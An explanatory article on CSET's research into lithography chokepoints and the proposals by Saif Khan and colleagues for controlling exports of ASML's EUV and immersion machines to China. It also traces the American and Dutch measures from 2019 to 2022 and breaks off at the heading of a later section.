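# CSET's research on lithography chokepoints and the export controls on ASML's machines

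## Lithography machines and the export rules before 2020

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and since 2019 export controls (rules requiring sellers to get a government's permission to send certain goods abroad) have kept the best of them out of China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made an early and unusually detailed public case for such controls. Georgetown University founded CSET in Washington in 2019, with a $55 million grant from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, to give policymakers research on how new technologies, especially AI, affect national security. From December 2019, CSET researchers, chiefly Saif Khan, argued that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan should together deny China the machines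 needed to make advanced chips.

### How a lithography machine prints a layer

VerWey (2024) likens lithography to developing a photograph in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. A fab, or chip factory, coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine then projects the pattern for one layer of the chip onto the wafer from a plate called a mask. The light changes the coating where it lands, and other machines etch away or add material along the pattern. The fab repeats this dozens of times, layer by layer, until the circuit is complete.

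Three numbers determine how fine a pattern the machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus onto the wafer. It equals the sine of the cone's half-angle times the refractive index of the medium between the last lens and the wafer. The factor k covers everything else, such as the design of the mask and the quality of the coating, and it cannot physically go below 0.25 for a single exposure. To print finer features, an engineer can shorten the wavelength, increase the numerical aperture or lower k.

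Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines had already raised the aperture about as far as it can go. The best of them use an argon fluoride laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, so immersion machines put a film of water under the lens, which raises it to 1.35. With k at 0.35, the value in the export rules, the formula gives a minimum feature size of 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nm. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, which gives 0.35 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or 14.3 nm. Its aperture is four times smaller, but its wavelength is fourteen times shorter, so it prints features about three and a half times finer.

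Light of that wavelength is very hard to produce and handle. VerWey describes how the machine fires high-powered lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each 30 micrometres across. Air and glass absorb the light, so near-perfect mirrors have to steer it through a vacuum. Research began in the 1980s, ASML shipped its first supposedly production-ready machines in 2013, and the first consumer devices with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. ASML reportedly makes only about 15 percent of the machine itself and relies on some 5,000 suppliers for the rest. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* that commercialising the technology took €6 billion and 17 years of research. This history largely explains why only one company makes these machines.

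Less advanced lithography machines also had few suppliers. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted only two companies, ASML and Japan's Nikon, that sold machines able to make chips at 90 nm and below at scale. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan together held over 90 percent of the market for all chipmaking equipment. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, had already identified lithography as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips with features of 45 nm and below.

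### Nodes and multiple patterning

The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing a node and labels it in nanometres, such as "7 nm". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the label once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip but no longer does, though a smaller number still means a more advanced process. A machine that prints 50 nm features in one exposure is therefore not limited to making "50 nm" chips.

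A lithography machine can print denser patterns than a single exposure allows if the fab exposes the same layer more than once. In this technique, called multiple patterning, the fab splits a dense pattern between two or more masks, each with lines far enough apart for the machine to print, and places the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. Every extra exposure adds a mask, more coating and etching, more machine time and another chance to misalign the sets of lines by a few nanometres, which spoils chips. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) states that fabs needed either immersion or EUV machines for nodes from 45 nm to 7 nm, and needed EUV at 5 nm.

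EUV replaces several of those exposures with one, but the machines are expensive. 3DTested's *TSMC’s Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses EUV on up to 14 layers in its 5 nm process, and that each layer takes roughly one machine for every 45,000 wafers a month. At about $120 million a machine in 2020, a fab producing 45,000 wafers a month would need some $1.7 billion of EUV equipment, which is consistent with Khan and Flynn's statement that EUV can cost more than a billion dollars per fab.

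### What older chips cost

A country without these machines can still make AI chips at older nodes, but those chips are expensive to use. Khan and Mann (2020), in *AI Chips*, estimated that older AI chips bring overall costs and delays at least ten times those of state-of-the-art ones, because larger transistors use far more electricity for the same calculation. CSET's companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, applied the tenfold figure to a typical chip life of three years and defined state of the art as 16 nm or below. It added that chips designed for AI are 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as general-purpose chips, for a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. Only the tenfold factor depends on lithography, so a Chinese firm limited to an older node could still gain the second advantage by designing its chips for AI.

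Khan and Mann's cost model estimates the cost of the same hypothetical chip at every node. The chip has 90.7 billion transistors, which at 5 nm fill 610 square millimetres, the size of Nvidia's P100 graphics processor. At older nodes, the same number of transistors takes up more silicon, so each wafer yields the equivalent of fewer chips.

Khan and Mann estimated the wafer price from TSMC's accounts and fab announcements. They fitted an exponential trend to the initial investment and capacity of 23 fab sites to get the capital invested per wafer at each node. They then wrote off 25.29 percent of the remaining value each year to get the capital used up per wafer in 2020. Depreciation had averaged 24.93 percent of TSMC's revenue from 2004 to 2018, so they multiplied that capital by about four to get a selling price. A TechSpot article, *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*,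 reprinted the results for the four newest nodes. The last row here is the wafer price divided by the chip price.

| 2020 estimates | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Fab investment for each wafer of yearly capacity | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Capital used up per wafer in 2020 | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
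| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Implied chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16/12 nm wafer but carries about six times as many chips, so the price per chip falls from $331 to $238. That is far less than a tenfold drop, so most of the penalty must come from electricity and from nodes older than these. Chips at 7 nm and 5 nm cost almost the same, and TechSpot reports that 5 nm uses 30 percent less power at equal performance. CSET's figures therefore suggest that a 7 nm chip, which immersion machines can produce, is a decent substitute for a 5 nm one if it is made as efficiently as TSMC makes it.

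Jones (2020), whose company sells rival cost models, sharply criticized the model in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*. Jones objected that Khan and Mann held the split between depreciation, other costs and profit constant, although it varies from node to node. Jones also thought the depreciation rate made no sense. TSMC writes off equipment evenly over five years and buildings over ten, so by 2020 it had nothing left to write off at 90 nm, and its newest 5 nm investment was losing somewhat less than 20 percent a year. Jones concluded that the model's price was too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not wrong by an order of magnitude. Correcting these errors would strengthen CSET's conclusion, because it would make old chips more expensive and new ones cheaper.

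The weight on electricity is more open to doubt. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that energy averaged only 9 percent of the combined cost of hardware and energy in frontier training, while AI chips made up 44 percent. At that share, if hardware costs stayed fixed, electricity use would have to rise about a hundredfold to make the total ten times larger. Hardware costs would also rise, since slower chips need more servers and cabling for the same work. Still, the model's few hundred dollars per chip is what a foundry charges. AI developers pay Nvidia's much higher price, and the electricity bill looks small compared with that. For a country that makes its own chips, the production cost may be the better measure.

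Other comparisons point in the same direction as CSET's but don't isolate the effect of the node. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, but that gain includes nine years of better chip design. Buteau, in *Compute is not a commodity*, cites a 33-fold gap between leading and trailing nodes from a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu. Buteau warns that the figure depends on the reference design, the price of electricity and how heavily the chips are used. Chips several generations old seem to be a poor basis for large-scale AI. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from 2020, and it should not be applied to a gap of one or two nodes.

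### Lists, licences and blacklists

Governments have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment since the Cold War. In 1996 those controls became part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary association whose 42 members agree on a list of weapons and civilian goods with military uses and base their national export rules on it. The members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Russia. Taiwan cannot join because of its legal status, but it models its own list on Wassenaar's. According to Khan's October 2020 brief, the common list covered more than 20 types of chipmaking equipment. Adding an item requires consensus, and IAPS notes that Russia's membership limits what the group can add.

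The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the American version, the Commerce Control List, which largely repeats the Wassenaar list. When Wassenaar members agreed on changes in December 2017, for example, BIS revised 50 entries to match, including the one that covers lithography. The American list can also apply to goods made abroad. The de minimis rule extends it to foreign products with more than a set share of controlled American content, and the foreign direct product rule extends it to some goods that foreign firms make with controlled American technology.

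Exporters needed a licence to sell equipment on the list, and officials decided case by case, mostly in the exporter's favour. Khan cites a 2002 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found licensing policy for chipmaking equipment "unclear and inconsistent", with officials approving most applications while aiming to keep China at least two generations behind. In 2018 companies filed only seven applications to export such equipment to China, and the government approved all seven. That number reflects the list's narrow coverage more than leniency towards lithography, since American firms sell very little lithography equipment. They do sell etching machines, but the United States had taken an important type off the list in 2016. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019.

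A second set of rules, the end-user controls, was much harsher. These apply to named organisations, whatever the item, and for most of the Chinese chip firms subject to them BIS applied a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the exporter could show a reason to grant it. In 2018 BIS put the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua, which had just built a $6 billion plant, on its Entity List over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Staff from the American supplier Applied Materials left the day the ban came out, engineers from KLA-Tencor, Lam Research and ASML soon followed, and in 2019 the company halted operations. Khan suggests that ASML may have joined the withdrawal because its machines are of little use in a fab that lacks American equipment for the other steps.

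Denying exports could also backfire. In 2015 BIS cut off several of China's national supercomputing centres from Intel's processors. The centres turned to Chinese-designed chips, and their Sunway TaihuLight was the most powerful supercomputer in the world from 2016 to 2018. China could design its own processors, but Fujian Jinhua had no other source for the equipment a fab needs.

### The 45 nm limit

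The decisive text for lithography was an entry a few lines long. In the European version of the list, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), the entry covers machines that either use a light source with a wavelength "shorter than 193 nm" or can print a "Minimum Resolvable Feature size" of 45 nm or less. A technical note gives the method for calculating that size, with a K factor of 0.35. In an endnote, Khan gives the American version of the formula as wavelength times 0.35, divided by numerical aperture.

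An EUV machine meets both tests, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a feature size of 14.3 nm by the formula. It therefore needed an export licence, which is why the Dutch government was able to decline to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China in 2019. The best immersion machine meets neither test. Its wavelength is 193 nm, when the rule requires a shorter one, and its feature size by the formula is 50 nm, which is above the 45 nm limit. Khan remarks that the 45 nm clause seems at first glance to cover immersion machines, and only the calculation shows that it does not.

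No machine that shines 193 nm light through water could have met the 45 nm threshold in the export rules. At that wavelength and a factor of 0.35, a machine needs a numerical aperture of 1.50 to reach 45 nm. The aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid under the lens, which for water at this wavelength is about 1.44.

Setting K below about 0.31 would have brought the best immersion machines under control, and real machines achieve lower values. ASML rates the NXT:2000i, the model Khan used as an example, at 38 nm, which implies a K of about 0.27. The formula also describes a single exposure and does not account for multiple patterning. As a result, a machine that fabs were already using to make 7 nm chips fell outside the control. The wording was still in the European list in January 2022, and changing it through Wassenaar would have required the agreement of every member,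 including Russia.

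## What CSET proposed, December 2019 to January 2021

Khan's first brief on lithography, from December 2019, did not recommend new controls. Khan called lithography machines China's main chokepoint, meaning an input that a country needs, cannot make itself and can buy from only a few suppliers. Machines for depositing, etching and inspecting layers, which American and Japanese firms dominate, were secondary chokepoints. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan withheld this equipment, Khan expected Chinese fabs to eventually be limited to 90 nm at best. Leading AI chips typically need 16 nm or smaller.

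Khan also listed the drawbacks of controls. Equipment makers would lose revenue, at least in the short run. China accounted for 15 percent of revenue at ASML, 28 percent at Nikon and 30 percent at Applied Materials, the largest American supplier. American firms would lose sales even under a ban on lithography machines alone, because a Chinese fab without lithography machines has no use for the etching machines that go with them. Suppliers might move operations to countries without controls, as had happened after the United States restricted satellite exports, and China might retaliate. Khan left it to a later paper to weigh all this. But the endnotes already contained much of the eventual plan: a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case licensing, a threshold of 45 or 65 nm, and a fallback in which the United States and Japan would restrict other equipment if the Netherlands did not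 join.

### Equipment before chips

In February 2020 Khan's colleague Carrick Flynn asked what a government could usefully control if it wanted to limit the spread of AI. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, compared software, algorithms, datasets, chips and chipmaking equipment. Companies give their general-purpose AI software away and want it to spread, so Flynn thought controls on it would fail and also damage American research. Existing rules covered software and data with specific military uses. Flynn considered chipmaking equipment far more promising because ASML made only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year, and they are very hard to copy, steal or smuggle.

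Flynn opposed broad controls on AI chips until governments had restricted chipmaking equipment. If the United States bans chips first, Chinese customers turn to Chinese chipmakers, which gain revenue and experience and can import foreign machines to expand. If it restricts equipment first, those customers have to keep buying chips from abroad, and the exporting countries can still cut off a particular buyer later.

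Flynn's example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer with Chinese-designed processors. It became the world's fastest less than a year and a half after the ban on Intel's processors. According to Flynn, the ban gave the Chinese processor industry hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned.

The example is weaker than it looks. A new processor usually takes longer than that to design and manufacture, so the Chinese project had probably begun before the ban, and the ban then guaranteed it a customer. The example also depends on the chips having been made in a Chinese fab with imported equipment, and Flynn wrote only that they "may have been". But the argument about sequence doesn't depend on this example, because a chip ban raises demand for Chinese chips, and Chinese fabs can meet that demand more easily if they can buy the best machines.

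### What China stood to lose

In April 2020, Khan and Flynn made a firm recommendation that the three countries presumptively deny licences for lithography machines that could make 45 nm chips or better, and close the gap in the wording that left immersion machines uncontrolled.

CSET's case rested partly on the economics of fabs. It counted 94 chipmakers with existing or planned capacity at 180 nm and below, but only three at 5 nm, where a fab costs more than $10 billion. If the world can support only a handful of such fabs, a subsidised Chinese one will probably displace one in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. Between 2014 and 2018 China's top chipmaker, SMIC, received subsidies worth over 40 percent of its revenue, against roughly 1 to 3 percent for TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Those three are so much bigger, however, that each received about as much money as SMIC did.

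Khan and Flynn used an industry database of fabs to estimate the effect of controls. Chinese firms had 15.2 percent of world capacity, measured in wafers a month. Without any of their capacity at 45 nm and below, their share would fall to 10.6 percent, a drop of about 30 percent. Khan and Flynn also adjusted for quality by counting transistors a month, which gives more weight to advanced fabs because they fit more transistors on each wafer. On that measure, the Chinese firms' share would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent, a drop of 93 percent.

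Khan and Flynn acknowledged that the data were rough. They treated every site as if it ran entirely at its smallest node, and included nodes that a company had only planned. They called much of SMIC's 14 nm capacity "aspirational", so China probably had less to lose than the 3 percent implies.

The figures also leave out foreign-owned fabs in China. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and others ran advanced plants there, and Khan and Flynn suggested that governments could keep licensing equipment for the existing plants but not for upgrades or new construction. If those plants were counted and exempted, the quality-adjusted share held by all fabs in China would fall only from 6.1 to 3.3 percent. What remained would belong to companies that have to obey allied export rules.

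Khan and Flynn's biggest assumption was that export controls would stop foreign suppliers from servicing the machines China had already bought, and that Chinese firms could not maintain them alone over the long term. A ban on sales stops a fab from expanding, but its existing capacity disappears only if the machines wear out and nobody in China can repair them. Khan and Flynn gave no date by which that capacity would be lost. As evidence that repair is expensive and difficult, they noted that refurbished machines make up a large share of equipment sales, but those sales also show that old machines can last a very long time. They also cited Fujian Jinhua, which halted operations after foreign engineers left, but that company was still installing its equipment. A fab that has been producing for years has its own trained staff and should cope better.

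By January 2021 Khan was more cautious on this point. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) called the failure to repair machines a "more speculative" effect that could occur only if governments also restricted the technical data needed for repairs. Khan also noted that Chinese fabs were stockpiling equipment. Controls on photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that coat each wafer, would act faster because fabs use them up.

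Khan found a historical parallel in the Soviet Union. It had spent $2 billion on more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 fabs. The CIA estimated in 1986 that without Western chip technology, the Soviet lag of eight to nine years would have grown by another decade.

### Where to draw the line

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* is the fullest version of CSET's plan. Khan proposed that governments first try to slow the growth of China's fabs. If that failed, they could restrict the software and licensed designs that Chinese engineers use to design chips. If either step kept China dependent on imports, they could then control who in China received advanced chips, and for what purpose.

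The effect of an equipment ban depends heavily on the node at which it starts. This table summarizes Khan's comparison of four thresholds and adds the estimated loss to equipment suppliers.

| | 45 nm and below | 28 nm and below | 16 nm and below | 5 nm and below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key equipment | Mostly immersion machines | Immersion machines and tools for new transistor materials | Tools for advanced transistor structures | EUV machines |
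| Cost of chips outside the ban, relative to 5 nm chips | 25 times | 13 times | 5 times | Under 2 times |
| Projected equipment spending in China, 2021 | $9.6 billion | $7.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $0 |
| China's existing capacity | Significant | Small | Minimal | None |
| Effectiveness | Moderate in the near term | High in at least the near term | High in the medium or long term | High in the long term, but with little effect on capacity |
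| Suppliers' lost gross margin | $8.2 billion | $6.3 billion | $0.92 billion | Minimal |

The cost multiples come from Khan and Mann's 2020 model, so they share its heavy weight on electricity.

Khan now described 45 nm, the threshold from the April paper, as the boldest option, and judged 28 or 16 nm "more sustainably effective". SMIC already had substantial capacity at 40 nm, so a ban at 45 nm would do little to reduce China's access to such chips. China was also trying to develop its own 28 nm equipment, but had made no comprehensive effort at 16 nm. The 16 nm threshold would also cost suppliers much less. Nearly half of the projected spending in China was for nodes between 28 and 16 nm, and exempting it would cut their losses by about 85 percent. Khan kept 5 nm as a fallback in case China made good progress on other equipment but still had no EUV machine.

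Khan favoured lithography partly because it is "highly specific to particular nodes", which should let governments aim at a chosen threshold. This holds at 5 nm, which needs EUV machines, and broadly at 28 nm, which needs immersion machines, but not at 16 nm. The same immersion machine can serve a 28 nm line and a 7 nm line, so a government that wants to allow 28 nm production but prevent 7 nm production has to control either other equipment or the buyer's use of the machine. A ban on all immersion machines would block 28 nm production too, with a larger loss to suppliers.

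Khan was also willing to negotiate the threshold. If China ended its chip subsidies, the allies could settle for a narrow ban on lithography and a few other core technologies at 16 nm and below. This is somewhat inconsistent with Khan's advice to use export controls only against risks to security and human rights, never for purely economic ends.

### Three ways to withhold equipment

Khan's option 1A was to control lithography only. The Netherlands would continue to block EUV machines, and the Netherlands and Japan would block immersion machines. Japan could also block the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it after exposure. The United States and Germany would control the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers inside EUV machines, to make it harder for China to build its own. Khan also wanted to keep the existing controls on slower methods, such as drawing patterns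 with a beam of electrons, because a military could use them to make chips in small numbers.

The companion report, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), explains why lithography came first. It rated China's strength in each part of the industry and found that China made no commercial EUV or immersion machines. Lithography machines draw the finest patterns, cost more than any other tool in the fab and face very little competition. EUV machines also reduce the number of other steps a fab needs, which makes lithography even more important relative to those steps. A ban on lithography machines therefore requires the agreement of only two other governments, and Chinese fabs would on their own stop buying the other machines for the same production line.

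If the Dutch refused, Option 1B called for the United States and Japan to lead controls on other equipment. Khan's candidates were atomic layer etching tools, which remove material one layer of atoms at a time; advanced ion implanters, which embed atoms in the silicon to change its electrical properties; and machines that measure and inspect wafers. Controls on some of these would need more partners, such as Britain for etching tools and Taiwan for implanters.

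Khan considered 1B clearly inferior. Many of these tools work at several nodes, so officials would have to refuse a machine to a 16 nm fab but allow the same machine at an older one. They might also have to refuse sales to any company that owned a 16 nm fab until it sold the fab. The controls would probably not last as long either, because China's best prospects for making its own tools lay outside lithography. Khan and colleagues already rated China's etching tools highly, with atomic layer etching the only kind it lacked.

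Option 1C combined the two. It was the most complicated, but Khan saw two advantages. If only lithography were restricted, China could spend billions of dollars a year on that one problem and import everything else. Under 1C it would have to replace every kind of controlled machine at once, and it might decide to import chips instead. The United States would also have more "skin in the game", which could help persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments. Under 1A, they would be restricting their own companies' products while the United States gave up little of its own. Khan conceded in an endnote that this difference was partly one of appearance, because advanced Chinese fabs would buy less American equipment anyway if they had no lithography machines.

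All three options depended on plurilateral controls, which are controls agreed between the few countries that make an item. Khan wanted controls only where every producing country took part and China could not make the item itself. Wassenaar was too slow for this, so Khan proposed a new forum centred on the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan. Its members would align their lists of controlled goods, their licensing policies and their lists of restricted companies. They would apply a presumption of denial to sales to Chinese fabs, and Congress would check that US officials kept to it.

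### What suppliers would lose

Khan used gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of making the goods, to estimate how much it would take to compensate the equipment makers. A supplier that loses a sale also avoids the cost of building the machine, so a payment equal to the lost margin should leave it no worse off.

The calculation starts with the $13.2 billion that fabs in China were expected to spend on equipment in 2021. American, Dutch and Japanese firms had 94 percent of the market and an average gross margin of 45 percent, and Khan assumed that sales would stay depressed for two years:

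$13.2 billion × 0.94 × 0.45 × 2 years = about $11.2 billion

That loss assumes a ban covering every fab in China. Nodes of 45 nm and below accounted for 72.7 percent of the spending, so a ban limited to those nodes would mean a loss of $8.2 billion after rounding. At 28 nm and below, the share was 56.4 percent and the loss would be $6.3 billion. At 16 nm and below, the share was only 8.2 percent and the loss would be $920 million.

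The two years come from the time needed to replace the fabs elsewhere. A new leading-edge fab takes about three years to build. Khan subtracted three months because suppliers have a backlog of orders, three months because chipmakers would have some warning of the controls, and six months because equipment starts to arrive before a fab is finished.

Khan called the figures "only illustrative", and they could be too high or too low. Including foreign-owned fabs in China, many of which Khan would have exempted, inflates the loss. But the calculation holds Chinese spending at its 2021 level, although Khan expected China's share of world capacity to keep growing. It also assumes that chipmakers elsewhere would start building almost immediately and fully replace the lost orders. Each further year of delay would add about $4.1 billion to the loss at the 45 nm threshold.

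Khan proposed that an American agency such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, pay the compensation as research funding. Dutch and Japanese companies would qualify too, which would give their governments a reason to join. The money would go to early-stage research useful to the whole industry, and the participants could share the results. Compensation at the 45 nm threshold would equal more than 40 percent of the roughly $9.4 billion that private companies spent each year on research into fab equipment. Khan acknowledged that firms might struggle to expand their research so quickly and might use some of the public money in place of their own.

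### The industry's warning

The chip industry expected far larger losses from restrictions on trade with China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned a study from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, Varas and Varadarajan (2020) estimated that the restrictions already in force would cost American chip firms 16 percent of their revenue, or $36 billion a year at 2018 levels. They estimated that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cost 37 percent, or $83 billion.

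BCG modeled how easily Chinese buyers could replace American suppliers for 32 types of chip. Where an established foreign competitor had at least 10 percent of the world market, it assumed that buyers would replace 50 to 100 percent of their American purchases under the existing restrictions. Where American firms held more than 90 percent, it assumed no replacement. Established non-American suppliers existed for over 70 percent of Chinese demand. American chip firms spend 17 to 20 percent of revenue on research, and BCG worried most that lower sales would lead to less research, worse products and further losses. It estimated that under a full ban, research spending would fall by 30 to 60 percent and South Korea would probably overtake the United States within a few years.

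Khan cited this study to support the plan, as a reason to avoid broad unilateral controls. The study and the plan conflict less than BCG's figures make it seem. The losses BCG estimated fall on companies that sell chips, and arise largely because rivals in Asian and European countries would keep selling to China. Khan's main proposal concerned equipment and required those countries to take part. Varas and Varadarajan also called for a "targeted and multilateral approach".

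Khan largely accepted the industry's position on chips. Khan proposed that the allies refuse chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the military, but otherwise keep selling them for civilian use. By Khan's figures, Chinese customers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Chinese subsidies were about $15 billion a year. Cutting off that trade could do severe and lasting damage to American chipmakers. Khan wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to report who bought them and how many, and supported bans only for military projects or developers acting dangerously. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of very large customers, because a banned buyer could otherwise rent the chips.

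The real dispute is over equipment sales, where Khan expected little long-term loss. Demand for chips would be the same wherever the fabs were, and those fabs would need roughly the same machines. Equipment that Chinese fabs could no longer buy would go to new fabs in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Khan and Flynn had quoted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said in January 2020 that machines barred from one country would go to customers in another. But Wennink was talking about EUV machines, which Flynn had noted ASML could not build fast enough to meet demand. A supplier with a waiting list can easily replace a lost customer, but it is less clear that suppliers of ordinary etching machines could do the same.

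Subsidies are another problem for Khan's argument, because they led Chinese fabs to buy more equipment than the market alone would justify. In late 2018 China was importing more American chipmaking equipment than Taiwan was, even though Taiwan had more fab capacity. Allied chipmakers would have no commercial reason to replace those extra purchases. Khan counted the loss of subsidies among the near-term costs, but the two-year estimate leaves out their effect.

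The BCG study also points to a cost that Khan's calculation omits. Varas and Varadarajan expected Chinese firms not subject to the restrictions to drop American suppliers as a precaution. If Chinese fabs did the same with equipment, the suppliers would also lose sales above the threshold, and Chinese toolmakers would gain customers who could help them improve their machines. Plurilateral controls would stop Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from taking this business from the Americans, but would not protect any of them from Chinese competitors.

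The lost-revenue argument was still in use in 2025. That year, *Decoupling Risks*, from the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), drew on the BCG work to model a gradual loss of all American chip sales to China. ITIF acknowledged that actual American controls had been much more limited. Its model, like BCG's, measures the harm from a broad break in the chip trade, which Khan had also advised against.

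## What the American, Dutch and Japanese governments adopted, 2018 to 2024

The Dutch government stopped EUV machines from going to China before CSET had published anything on lithography. It had first licensed ASML, in 2018, to sell one to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, which relies mainly on unnamed sources, describes the later American campaign against the sale.

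American officials first looked for a way to block the sale of the $150 million machine themselves. The de minimis rule applied only if American components made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value, and a Commerce Department audit reportedly found that they did not. The officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch government, and held at least four rounds of talks. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials handed over an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology. Shortly afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence.

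The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, publicly confirmed the pressure in January 2020. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) quotes his view that the technology "does not belong in certain places". Fortune (2024) attributes the ban to American rules imposed in 2019, but according to Reuters, Washington had no rule that could block the sale.

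Khan's first brief on lithography appeared in December 2019, so CSET cannot have caused the Dutch decision. Immersion machines were still unrestricted, and ASML expected its sales in China to grow in 2020.

In December 2020 BIS added SMIC to its Entity List. It applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology, and considered other items case by case. Immersion machines did not meet that test, because fabs also use them at 28 nm. BIS also lacked jurisdiction over Dutch machines with little American content.

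### The AI commission and CSET's staff in government

CSET's clearest route to influence was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. The commission published its final report in March 2021, two months after Khan published his fullest version of the plan. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action*, which contains the report's detailed proposals, recommends that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for exports of EUV and immersion machines to China. The commission wanted to keep China two generations behind in advanced chips and expected the controls to make repairs harder at China's existing fabs.

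The commission also suggested, citing Khan's January 2021 paper, that the United States might later restrict atomic layer etching tools together with Japan and Britain. It wanted to control the same resist processing tools and EUV components that Khan had listed. Like Khan, it opposed sweeping controls on ordinary chips and proposed that exporters report their sales of high-end AI chips. It seems very likely that the commission's staff worked from Khan's paper. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was also one of the 15 commissioners.

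Tarun Chhabra, previously a senior fellow at CSET, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security in January 2021. Matheny joined the White House that March to work on the same subject. Khan also took a post at the Council, and later advised the Commerce Secretary on emerging technologies.

The citation and the appointments are on the public record. The claim that these officials turned CSET's plan into regulation is an inference, though a reasonable one, since their jobs covered the subject. However, Matheny left to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute, about three months before the main American rule came out. American officials had also been trying to keep advanced lithography from China since 2018, and anyone looking for the most important machine after EUV would have arrived at immersion. The rule also differed from CSET's advice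 in important ways.

### Washington moves first

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The equipment controls were meant to stop Chinese firms from making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers. The logic threshold matches one of the two thresholds Khan favoured in January 2021.

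The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the rule in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. BIS listed 11 types of equipment that fabs use only for advanced chips and required a licence to send them anywhere in China. It applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs, a sharp change from the case-by-case approvals Khan described in 2020. BIS reviewed applications for foreign-owned fabs in China case by case, and soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations.

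Most equipment works at both old and new nodes, and BIS restricted its sale according to what the buyer makes, an approach called end-use control. SMIC could no longer buy this equipment from American suppliers for its 14 nm fabs, but it could for its 28 nm fabs. This was a practical answer to the difficulty Khan had seen in controlling such equipment, but it requires officials to know what each fab is making and to notice if the owner moves a machine.

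BIS also required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, for example by servicing machines. It restricted supplies to Chinese toolmakers, and in December 2022 it put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. The company's best machine was then a prototype that used argon fluoride light without water. CSIS judged its DUV technology to be more than 15 years behind Dutch and Japanese machines.

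The October rule left a large gap in lithography, because American firms make very few lithography machines. It also reversed part of CSET's plan. Flynn had wanted equipment controls before any broad chip restrictions, and Khan had wanted civilian chip sales to continue. BIS instead required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China, while ASML could still ship its best immersion machines there. For more than a year, Chinese AI firms had a new reason to buy Chinese chips while Chinese fabs could still buy the machines to make them.

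### The argument over acting alone

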